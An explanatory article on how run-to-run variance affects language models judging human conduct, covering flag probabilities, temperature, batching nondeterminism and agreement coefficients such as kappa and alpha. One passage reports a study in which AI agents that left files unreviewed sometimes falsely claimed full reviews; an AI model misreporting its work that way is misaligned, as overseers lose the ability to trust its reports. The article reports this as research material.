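# How run-to-run variance affects language models as judges of human conduct

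## What it means for a model to judge conduct reliably

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a description of what somebody said or did and give an opinion on it. Online forums can use them to decide whether a comment breaks a rule, researchers use them to rate how respectfully police officers speak to drivers, and people ask them who was wrong in a quarrel. In each case the model is judging human conduct, and somebody may lose a forum account or a friendship as a result.

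A model that judges the same comment twice, with the same instructions, may find a violation the first time and none the second. How much this run-to-run variance matters depends on how often it happens, in which cases, and what people do with the verdicts. Most measurements of it come from a related field, where models grade other models' answers. The same calculations apply to judgments of human conduct, but the rates may differ.

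### What goes into a verdict and what comes out

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a study of models that grade AI answers, treats each judgment as a random mapping from inputs to an output. With small changes, the scheme also fits judgments of conduct. The inputs are an item, an instruction, a model and its settings. The *item* is the single thing being judged, such as a comment, a transcript or an account of a dispute. The instruction contains a written rule or a rating scale. The model is a particular release, or *version*. Its best-known setting is *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). The output is the *verdict*, a category or a score, often with a few lines of reasons.

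The simplest case of judging conduct is applying a forum rule. Reddit's politics forum forbids "incivility or personal attacks towards users", one of the community rules listed in *MoMoE* (2025), a study of AI-assisted moderation. A model that enforces the rule receives its text and a comment, and returns "violation" or "no violation". Similarly, the prompt template in *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, lists what is permitted and forbidden, followed by the text to be judged. It treats everything as compliant unless it clearly violates a forbidden rule, so the verdict can depend on what counts as a clear violation. "You are an idiot" clearly attacks a user, but a moderator could defend either answer for "Nobody who had read the article could write that".

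Other uses need finer verdicts. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) had models predict ratings for the officer and the driver, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), and write a rationale. For everyday disputes, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used five labels, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault", plus a paragraph of explanation.

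The written rule deserves as much attention as the model. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to language models as Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic comments, goes out of use. In the new systems, the policy is written in ordinary prose, and the model has to interpret it anew for every item and decide whatever the wording leaves open.

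*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a study by two Reddit employees, measured how ambiguity changes as rules become more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was given a post, the rules and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post, and had to judge whether the rules supported that decision. It assessed the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit three times, with only the amount of rule text changing. With rule headings alone, it judged that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and examples, and to 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and edge cases. The study recorded ambiguity as the model reported it and did not measure whether verdicts changed when the same input was run again, but the results suggest that vague rules may cause some of the inconsistency attributed to the model.

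### Steady and wrong

*Reliability* is how consistent a model's verdicts are when conditions that should not matter change. A highly reliable judge can still have very little *validity*, which is how closely its verdicts track the conduct they are supposed to measure.

In Chance and Chang's study, some models gave consistent reasons for their judgments but still agreed poorly with human annotators. The study used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted communities also use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five annotators from those communities had labelled each post. The models had to say whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and why. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 7B model called WildChat) gave essentially identical reasons in all three runs. But across all the systems in the study, agreement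 with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero.

The extreme case was WildGuard, a moderation model, which flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. The test was a little unfair because WildGuard was designed to screen requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to translate its output into their own labels. But the argument holds however good the model is. A platform that reran WildGuard on those posts to check its labels would have found no problem.

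Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always prefers whichever of two answers comes first would agree with itself perfectly. Among 21 models grading AI answers, they found two that came worryingly close to this, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had self-agreement of at least 0.95 and a marked bias towards one position.

Reliability matters as well as validity, because inconsistent judgments guarantee a minimum error rate. If a model flags a comment in seven runs out of ten, it is wrong about that comment at least three times in ten, whichever answer is correct. Consistency also matters in itself to the people subject to a rule. Moderation practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that members break rules more readily when they cannot tell what is acceptable, and that inconsistent enforcement tempts scammers to risk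 being caught.

### The flag probability

Most of what follows depends on how often a model flags the same item, as in "seven runs out of ten." A *rerun* is the same request sent again with the same model name, instructions and settings. An item's *flag probability*, p, is the share of reruns in which the model would judge it a violation. "You are an idiot" presumably has a p close to 1, and a comment about the weather a p close to 0. The remark about not having read the article might have a p of 0.7. A *borderline item* is one like this, with a p well away from both 0 and 1.

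The value of p depends on the whole set-up as well as the item, so the same comment may have a different p if the wording of the rule, the model version or the temperature changes. A single verdict is also not enough to infer p, because the model writes "violation" in the same confident prose whether p is 0.7 or 0.99.

The only direct way to estimate p is to ask the model the same question many times. O'Herlihy and Català did this on an unusual scale, putting 100 contested moderation decisions through their model 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.1, close to the least random setting. They counted how often the model found each decision indefensible under the rules, which works like a flag probability for the moderator's decision. That share lay between 10% and 90% for 44 of the 100 cases. Another 48 were stably defensible and 8 stably indefensible. The 44% figure doesn't carry over to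 ordinary traffic, because half the sample consisted of cases that had already wavered in an earlier test. But it does show that many items can be borderline even when the settings leave little room for chance.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) argued in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that even if a model's output repeats perfectly at zero temperature, it is still only one sample from the model's distribution, a condition they call "fixed randomness". "Sample" is a loose word here, since at zero temperature the model is meant to take the most likely token every time. Still, fixing the output hides how close a comment was to the line between two verdicts, and changing the temperature doesn't make a borderline comment clear-cut.

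### Three numbers called a "flip rate"

Suppose a comment has p = 0.7. How unstable is the model's verdict on it? There are at least three reasonable answers.

The *minority share* is the chance that one run departs from the model's usual verdict, here 30%. *Pair disagreement* is the chance that two runs give different verdicts. Either the first run flags the comment and the second clears it (0.7 × 0.3), or the reverse (0.3 × 0.7), for a total of 42%. Two people who post the same words under the same rule therefore have a 42% chance of being treated differently. The third measure is whether three runs all match. All three flag the comment 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three clear it 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the verdicts differ the remaining 63% of the time.

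| Measure | Formula for a yes-or-no verdict | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 30% | 5% |
| Pair disagreement | 2p(1 − p) | 42% | 9.5% |
| No match in three runs | 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ | 63% | 14% |
| Any change in ten runs | 1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰ | 97% | 40% |

The last row extends the third measure to ten runs. The problem with measuring whether a verdict ever changes is that the chance of seeing a change grows with the number of runs, even when the model stays the same. An item with p = 0.95 gets the same verdict in three runs most of the time, but over ten runs it has a 40% chance of getting a different verdict at least once.

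Researchers have used the name "flip rate" for all of these measures. Yagubyan uses it for the minority share. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, uses it for pair disagreement and calls the share of items that ever change the "waver fraction", warning that this fraction rises with the number of runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, a study of when models refuse harmful requests, counts a prompt as flipped if any of 20 combinations of temperature and random seed gives a different decision. Norman and colleagues use "position flip rate" for a measure based on swapping the order of two answers, not on reruns. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) calls pair disagreement "test–retest disagreement". The "wiggle rate" in *Jagged Judges* (2026), which is the share of reruns that differ from the first verdict, is in effect the same measure.

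Different measures of instability are easy to confuse, even within one paper. Yagubyan found a mean flip rate of 13.6% for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choosing between AI answers, and described this as roughly one evaluation in seven changing on a rerun. But the flip rate is the average share of runs that gave the less common answer. With that average at 13.6%, the chance that two runs disagree could be anywhere from 13.6% to about 24%. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so these were not pure reruns. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared how often their models failed to give the same verdict in all three runs with how often verdicts on edited stories departed from the usual one. For equally unstable items, the first rate is 1.5 to 3 times the second, so the comparison makes noise look larger than it is.

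An average can also hide which cases are unstable. A mean pair disagreement of 4.2% could come from 1,000 comments that each have a p of about 0.98, or from 900 comments that always get the same verdict and 100 with p = 0.7. In practice, the instability seems to be concentrated in a minority of items. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature zero on a benchmark of AI answers and found that two runs differed on 4.9% of verdicts. Among the items whose verdicts changed at all, the rate was around 40%, which means that about one item in eight accounted for all the disagreement.

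### One person's verdict and the average over many

If the model judges the second of those two mixtures twice (the 900 plain comments and the 100 with p = 0.7), about 42 authors get a different verdict the second time. Some go from flagged to cleared and others the reverse, so the changes mostly cancel if chance acts separately on each comment. The number of flagged comments typically differs between the two runs by about six out of 1,000.

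So how much this noise matters depends on the question. Someone tracking whether a forum's average civility has fallen since last year can nearly ignore it, but it can decide the outcome for the author of one borderline comment.

Overall results can stay stable even when individual verdicts do not. In Ayyagari's experiment, 4.9% of verdicts were unstable, but they never changed which of the ten competing AI models beat the fixed baseline and which lost to it. In O'Herlihy and Català's contested sample, nearly half of the cases were unstable, but the share of defensible decisions stayed between 71.1% and 73.0% as they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0.

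Averages can still be unreliable. Where the competitors were close and the judge noisier, as with two Claude Sonnet models in Ayyagari's study, the membership of the top three or top five changed between roughly half of all pairs of runs. Averaging also doesn't cancel an error that pushes every item the same way. If a new version of the model raised p from 0.7 to 0.8 for all 100 borderline comments, it would label about ten more of them as violations per run, and repeating the runs would not remove the difference.

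Some averages cover very few items. A department could score each officer by the share of stops in which a model finds disrespect. If an officer had only twelve stops on file, all borderline at p = 0.7, that score would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points from run to run, even though nothing the officer said had changed.

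## Why the same request can return a different verdict

A language model writes its verdict one token at a time. Before each token, it calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A verdict can change between runs because the software picks tokens at random or because the scores themselves come out slightly differently. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the highest-scoring token every time, which removes the random choice but not the differences in the scores.

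Most of the experiments in this section had models grade AI output, and none had them judge human conduct, but verdicts should vary for the same reasons in content moderation.

### From scores to a verdict

Suppose a model has to answer with a single token, "yes" for a violation or "no" for none. In the standard formula, as Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, set it out, a token's probability is proportional to e^(y/T), where y is its score and T is the temperature. With two candidates, only the gap between their scores matters:

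p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

| Lead of "yes" over "no" | p at temperature 1 | p at 0.5 | p at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 73% |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap between two tokens' scores. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the top-scoring token. Engineers call this *greedy decoding*.

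By this formula, a low temperature should make nearly every verdict consistent across runs, yet in 44 of O'Herlihy and Català's 100 contested cases, the rate of a given verdict was still between 10% and 90% at a temperature of 0.1. A one-token answer would fall in that range only if the lead was under 0.22, equivalent to a 55–45 split or closer at temperature 1. Either many of those cases were very closely balanced, or the randomness entered before the verdict.

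Variation can enter before the verdict because models often write out their reasons first, and every word affects what comes next. Suppose a model repeatedly judges the comment "Nobody who had read the article could write that" (the percentages here are invented). In 40% of runs, it starts by noting that the comment accuses another user of not reading, and goes on to find a violation. In 35% it starts with the argument the user was answering, and in 25% with the wording of the rule, and in both cases it clears the comment. The flag probability is then 40%. But because the reasons have already settled the verdict by the time the model states it, the final token may have a probability close to 1 in every run, even though the item is borderline.

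Longer answers also give runs more chances to diverge. Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, ten times each on multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. The longer a model's answers were, the less stable they tended to be, though harder questions may explain this correlation by producing both longer and less certain answers. Runs can also differ in wording but reach the same answer. On a task about humorous misspellings of band and film names, GPT-4o's ten responses to a question were never all identical, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of the questions, compared with only half on college mathematics.

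Raising the temperature usually makes verdicts vary more between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 AI replies for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), rating each reply five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores ranked the replies about equally well at every temperature.

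Temperature doesn't have this effect everywhere. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on finding faults in written requirements, which state what a product must do. The model's median accuracy stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 from temperature 0 to temperature 1. Individual verdicts may have changed more than this suggests, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in overall accuracy. The variation between runs showed no steady trend as temperature rose, and it was still present at low temperatures.

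Sometimes nobody has chosen the temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that tests AI systems for safety and uses a language model to mark each response pass or fail. The program sent its requests without a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%. Both the minority share and pair disagreement peak at about that level, when p is 0.5, so the verdict on that item was close to a coin toss, which a single run would not have shown.

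### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Tamba then set the temperature to zero, which reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Across 690 requests to two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even with a further setting that allowed only the top-scoring token. Seven items are too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough to disprove the common assumption that a temperature of zero guarantees the same verdict every time. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), for example, used three models to grade chatbot replies about mental health and lowered their temperature from the usual 0.5 to 0 for "deterministic, reproducible verdicts".

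Rounding can change a model's scores and its top token for the same input, even though both should in theory stay the same. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

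A model's scores come from many such additions, which graphics processors split into chunks before combining the results. Providers save money by processing different customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can affect how the additions are split. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the rounding when a moderator sends an identical request again.

These differences are usually too small to matter. A shift in the third decimal place has no effect if "yes" scores 3 points higher than "no", but it can reverse their order if they are almost level, and greedy decoding always picks the word with the higher score. A near-tie can also occur before the verdict. If two words are almost level in the first line of the model's reasons, rounding can determine which one it writes, and the model generates the rest of the text based on that word.

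Atil and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own processors, without the usual techniques for serving requests faster, its outputs were identical each time. The model and processors were therefore not enough to cause the variation by themselves, which suggests that the way providers serve requests contributes to it.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found the same pattern in models that chose the safer of two AI answers. Some judges changed their votes at temperature zero, which the paper attributed to small numerical noise when the two options had similar scores. It added that a changed vote may not be a fault, since the two answers might be about equally safe. That defence is weaker for moderation, because a forum has to either remove a comment or leave it up and cannot record a tie as a researcher can.

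Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor. A *batch-invariant* kernel adds the numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model gave 80 different responses in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. Didenko and colleagues report that deterministic serving reduces the amount of work a system can do in a given time by roughly a third, and that commercial providers don't guarantee determinism.

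Batch-invariant kernels may not fully remove this variation in practice. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) ran an open model with these kernels on their own server and asked it to rank ten worked solutions to an arithmetic problem. Excluding malformed replies, two runs gave the same ranking 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The test covered one model on one set-up, and Zhu and Zhang did not establish why the kernels fell short. Operators who need determinism should test for it on a busy server.

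### How much variation is left at zero

Ayyagari tested three Claude models the same way as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten reruns at temperature zero. The models compared pairs of AI answers to prompts from two collections, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The table gives each judge's pair disagreement.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
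| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 40, almost entirely because some judges changed their verdicts on many more items than others. On items where the verdict changed at all, two runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time, whichever model was judging. Most of these items had more than one minority verdict in ten runs, and about half of Gemini's on Arena-Hard split seven to three or closer. So even under the setting that is supposed to remove chance, a minority of items had intermediate probabilities of being flagged, as they would with sampling.

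It is hard to tell how much of the gap between judges comes from the models themselves, because all four ran on Google's cloud platform and Ayyagari could see only their outputs. Ayyagari suggests batching and hardware differences as likely causes of the variation, along with the design of models that route each token through only some of their parts, since other requests in the batch can affect the route. The study did not test these causes or switch off caching, which lets a provider return a stored answer instead of running the model again. Some of Haiku's steadiness might therefore come from caching, and all the rates may be too low.

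Verdicts varied more on a harder grading task. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, Kimi K3 marked 100 of the model's replies as usable or not at temperature zero. Four passes over the same file found 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable replies, and 18 of the 100 items changed verdict at least once in the last three passes. A developer comparing two versions of the model could easily have mistaken the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest counts for progress.

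Some runs return no verdict. In two of the *Agaram 2.5B* passes, Kimi K3 spent its whole 8,000-token allowance on reasoning for 21 long items, and the developers had to grade these again with a larger allowance. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, mainly because the text got stuck in a repetitive loop and hit its limit. Gemini had an unusually small reasoning budget in that pilot, so the rate isn't typical. But a moderation system still needs a rule for these replies, and if the rule is to leave the comment up, an aborted run has the same effect as a "no violation" verdict.

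Zhu and Zhang set two pass marks before collecting any data, and both results fell short. In the first check, the model qwen3.7-plus was given four unfinished solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that each would reach the right answer. The median rank correlation between repeats, where 1 means identical order, had to be at least 0.90 but was 0.40. In the second, a model ranked ten solutions and then received exactly the same requests a day later. At least 99 of 100 rankings had to match, but only 78 did.

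The first check failed mostly because the model had little basis for ranking the solutions. In about 84% of the problems, all four were right or all four were wrong. The median gap between the two closest estimates was about three ten-billionths. The estimates changed by a median of only 0.7 percentage points between repeats, but that was enough to reorder solutions so close together.

The second check was also strict, because a ranking of ten candidates failed if any of its 45 pairs changed order. On the same 100 requests, the top choice stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order. A yes-or-no verdict on a comment doesn't involve a long ranking, so these two figures are better guides to moderation than the 78%.

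In follow-up tests, runs on the same day matched about as often as runs on different days (80.5% against 80.0%), so an overnight change to the model is unlikely to be the cause. The problem appeared across four providers, each running a different model, with 74% to 88% of rankings repeating on the same day.

The small shifts in the first check may be the most useful numbers for moderation. The model answered with a single token and wrote no reasons, so no differences in earlier generated text could affect its answer, and Zhu and Zhang averaged out any preference for one answer label. Repeated estimates still differed by more than 8 percentage points about one time in twenty, and by almost 17 in the worst case. These shifts would not change the verdict on a comment the model put at 95%, but they could easily change it at 52%.

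### Steadier judges

If near-ties cause most of the changes, a model's verdicts should change between runs only in borderline cases. Two recent studies are consistent with this.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review large sets of files and then report on their work. In 774 reviews, the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of these reports eight times, deciding whether it admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a full review. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. Deciding whether someone reported their work honestly is fairly close to judging conduct, although these reports came from AI agents rather than people.

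The judge had an easier task than most moderators because it received the report with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, and mostly had to check one against the other. The result is still notable because, according to Tamba, Opus 4.8 doesn't accept a temperature setting, so clear evidence may do more for consistency than a low temperature.

Even so, the 91.1% unanimity rate makes the verdicts seem steadier than they are. Verdicts on the other 8.9% of reviews changed at least once. Depending on how evenly those verdicts split, two single judgments would disagree on between 2% and 7% of all reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 4.9% in Ayyagari's study falls within that range.

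In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a different kind of judge, the *decision model*, which writes no reasons and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. For a yes-or-no question, the user converts this probability into a verdict with a cutoff of 0.5. The items judged included students' chemistry answers and chatbots' replies to health questions. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent the requests for 106 submissions a second time, every decision-model verdict that changed came from a probability within 0.1 of the cutoff.

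This is close to the range of movement that Zhu and Zhang measured. The probability also shows the user which verdicts might change on another run, which a written verdict doesn't. But it is different from the flag probability. A comment that scores 0.58 goes over the cutoff on nearly every rerun, so its flag probability is close to 1, even though the score indicates low confidence.

### What a forced repeat is worth

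A platform that wants identical verdicts can run its own model with batch-invariant kernels. It can also store each verdict and return it whenever the same request arrives, which takes less compute.

Setting the temperature to zero is becoming harder. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0 because it allowed no other value, and one provider that Zhu and Zhang tried accepted only 0.6. Google still lets users choose the temperature for its Gemini 3 models but recommends 1.0, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), a study of chatbots taking a physics test. Google warns in its guide that lower values can make the models worse at complex tasks.

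Repeatable verdicts are useful because two people who post exactly the same words should get the same treatment, and someone reviewing an appeal may want to reproduce the original decision. But a repeatable verdict on a borderline comment is still arbitrary. If the model has a 0.7 probability of flagging a comment and the platform stores the first answer, there is a 30% chance that the platform stores the less common answer and repeats it from then on.

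Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, gives the more common verdict when the answer is a single token. It may not when the model writes out its reasons first. In the invented example above, the opening that led to a violation had a probability of 40%, and the two that led to clearing the comment had 35% and 25%. Greedy decoding would start with the 40% opening and flag the comment every time, although 60% of sampled runs would clear it.

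Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an estimate of an overall rate more accurate either. Didenko and colleagues summarise an argument by Miller, who warned that it can turn noise that repeated runs would reduce into noise that they can't. Suppose the flag probabilities of comments on a forum are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a researcher estimates the share of violations by having the model judge each comment in a random sample once. Each verdict, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of 1/4. Of this, 1/12 comes from differences between the comments' flag probabilities and 1/6 from chance in the individual runs. The researcher could reduce the second part by having the model judge each comment several times.

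At temperature zero, a perfectly repeatable one-token judge would flag every comment with a flag probability above 0.5 and clear every comment below it. The variance would still be 1/4, but it would come entirely from differences between comments, so running the judge again would not reduce it. The estimated share of flagged comments might also shift. For example, if comments became steadily more common as flag probability rose from 0 to 1, with an average probability of 2/3, the temperature-zero judge would flag 3/4 of them rather than 2/3.

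Caching can also hide borderline items. If a platform reruns its judge to find them but gets stored verdicts back, every item will look stable. Ayyagari recommends switching the cache off for such checks. Where a provider doesn't allow this, adding a different meaningless string to each request would bypass the cache, but the test would then also measure the effect of those small changes to the prompt.

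Storing verdicts also doesn't help with comments that are nearly the same. If a second user posts the remark about the article with an extra comma, the platform has no stored verdict for that version and has to run the model again. It could then remove one comment and leave the other up, even though each verdict would stay the same whenever anyone checked it.

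## How agreement statistics score repeated verdicts

Pair disagreement describes one item at a time. For a whole batch of verdicts, researchers usually report an agreement coefficient, a number that reaches 1 when every verdict matches. Statisticians designed most of these coefficients for human raters, such as two doctors reading the same X-rays, but researchers who study language models treat each run as a rater. The choice of coefficient matters because two widely used ones can give 0.58 and 0.96 for the same verdicts.

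### Two runs over a thousand comments

Suppose a model judges 1,000 forum comments twice. It flags 50 in each run, but only 30 comments are in both sets.

| | Flagged in run 2 | Cleared in run 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in run 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Cleared in run 1 | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that get the same verdict both times, here (30 + 930)/1,000, or 96%. It works for any set of categories and equals 100% minus the average pair disagreement. When violations are rare, though, it is high almost regardless of what the model does. Artstein gives an example from human text annotation, in which passages that rename genes made up about 200 of 19,000 tokens. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 tokens would still agree on 98% of the tokens.

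*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. "Chance" has a specific meaning here: each run flags as many comments as it really did, but which ones it flags has nothing to do with the other run. Two unrelated runs that each flag 5% of comments would both flag 0.25% of them and both clear 90.25%, so they would match on 90.5%. Kappa is the improvement over that figure, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

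κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

Cohen's kappa is suited to two sets of verdicts in unordered categories. It measures how well two runs pick out the same items, given how many each run picks. If a model judged 1,000 comments twice and flagged 500 in each run, with 480 in common, the runs would agree on 96% of the comments. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be 0.92.

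Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had 12 models judge AI output for faults such as harmful advice, using three prompts and running each combination five times at temperature zero. Percent agreement never fell below 95.54%. They left out a chance-corrected coefficient because it differed so little from percent agreement. That was reasonable for their 534 items, which contained similar numbers of good and bad cases. But if a model flagged 5% of a forum's comments, 95.54% agreement between two runs would mean a kappa of about 0.53.

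### The re-flag failure rate

The model flagged 50 comments in the first run and cleared 20 of them in the second. The *re-flag failure rate* is the share of items flagged in one run that the model does not flag when it judges them again, which here is 40%.

The re-flag failure rate matters most to somebody who has just lost an account, because it covers only people whose comments the model flagged on the first run. An identical second run would have cleared two in five of them. The 96% agreement mostly reflects the 930 comments that the model cleared twice, whose writers never heard from a moderator. People whose comments were cleared on the first run face much less uncertainty, since the model flagged only 20 of those 950 comments (2.1%) on the second. In the version with 500 flags per run, the same 96% agreement goes with a re-flag failure rate of 4%.

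De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) make a similar argument about medical diagnosis in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*. They argue that a doctor wants to know whether a colleague would give the same patient the same diagnosis, and that kappa can't show this because its value depends on how varied the other patients are. They recommend reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. Positive agreement is twice the number of comments flagged in both runs, divided by the total number of flags across both runs, here 60/100 or 0.60. Negative agreement, calculated the same way for cleared comments, is 0.98. When both runs flag the same number of comments, the re-flag failure rate is 1 minus positive agreement.

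The rate also takes little computation to measure, because a platform only has to rerun the comments it flagged, which means 50 comments here instead of 1,000. But with only 50 comments, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 flagged comments.

Like average pair disagreement, this rate doesn't show how the risk is spread across comments. The model would produce the table above, on average, if it flagged each of 83 comments with probability 0.6 and never flagged the rest. It would produce almost the same table if it always flagged 30 comments and flagged each of the other 970 about 2% of the time. In the first case, every flagged author has a 40% chance of being cleared on a rerun. In the second, 30 of the flagged authors have no chance of being cleared, and the other 20 are nearly certain to be. A third run would distinguish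 the two cases, because the model would again flag about 60% of the twice-flagged comments in the first case and nearly all of them in the second.

### More runs, graded scores and missing verdicts

Studies that use more than two runs, or scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, need other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) matches coefficients to the type of data and the number of raters. The table does the same for reruns.

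| Coefficient | Data it fits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | How often do two runs match? |
| Cohen's kappa | Two runs, unordered categories | How far above chance do these two runs match? |
| Weighted kappa | Two runs, ordered categories | The same, with large gaps counting for more |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more runs, unordered categories, no missing verdicts | How far above chance does an average pair of runs match? |
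| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more runs, any scale, missing verdicts allowed | How large is the disagreement compared with chance? |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more runs, numerical scores | How much of the variance comes from real differences between items? |
| McDonald's omega | Several runs, numerical scores | How reliable is the total over all the runs? |

*Weighted kappa* divides the average gap between two runs' ratings by the average gap expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. With linear weights, a move from 1 to 5 counts four times as much as a move from 4 to 5. With quadratic weights, which square the gap, it counts sixteen times as much. Suppose a model rates 100 traffic stops for respect twice, using each rating from 1 to 5 for 20 stops in each run, but 20 stops get a different rating the second time. If those 20 ratings each change by one point, kappa is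 0.875 with linear weights and 0.95 with quadratic weights. If they each change by four points, it is 0.5 with linear weights and 0.2 with quadratic weights.

| How the 20 ratings changed | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbours, such as 4 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The weighted versions describe the severity of the changes better, but quadratic weights can understate changes that have consequences. If a department opens a complaint whenever a stop scores 2 or less, a change from 3 to 2 leads to a complaint against the officer, but quadratic weights barely count it.

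*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any number of runs. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of runs that match. If ten runs on a comment split seven to three, 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all items, and the chance level depends on each category's share of all verdicts. Pooling the verdicts this way suits reruns, which are interchangeable. Cohen's kappa uses a separate flagging rate for each rater, which makes more sense for two people, since one may be stricter.

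Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines *alpha* in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For the 1,000 comments, alpha is 1 − 0.04/0.095, or 0.58 again. Alpha works for categories, ranks and scores, with a suitable measure of distance for each. It also works when some runs have no verdict because the reply got stuck in a loop or ran out of tokens. But leaving those runs out may make the judge look more consistent than it is, because models seem more likely to run out of tokens on long or difficult items.

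The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) applies to numerical scores:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from error)

Suppose a model's scores for the same traffic stop vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the stops differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1, the ICC is 1/1.25, or 0.80. In a department where nearly every officer is polite, and the stops differ by only 0.3, the ICC falls to 0.26, even though the model is just as steady. De Vet and colleagues make the same point about weighing people, where an error of half a kilogram matters little for adults but a lot for newborn babies.

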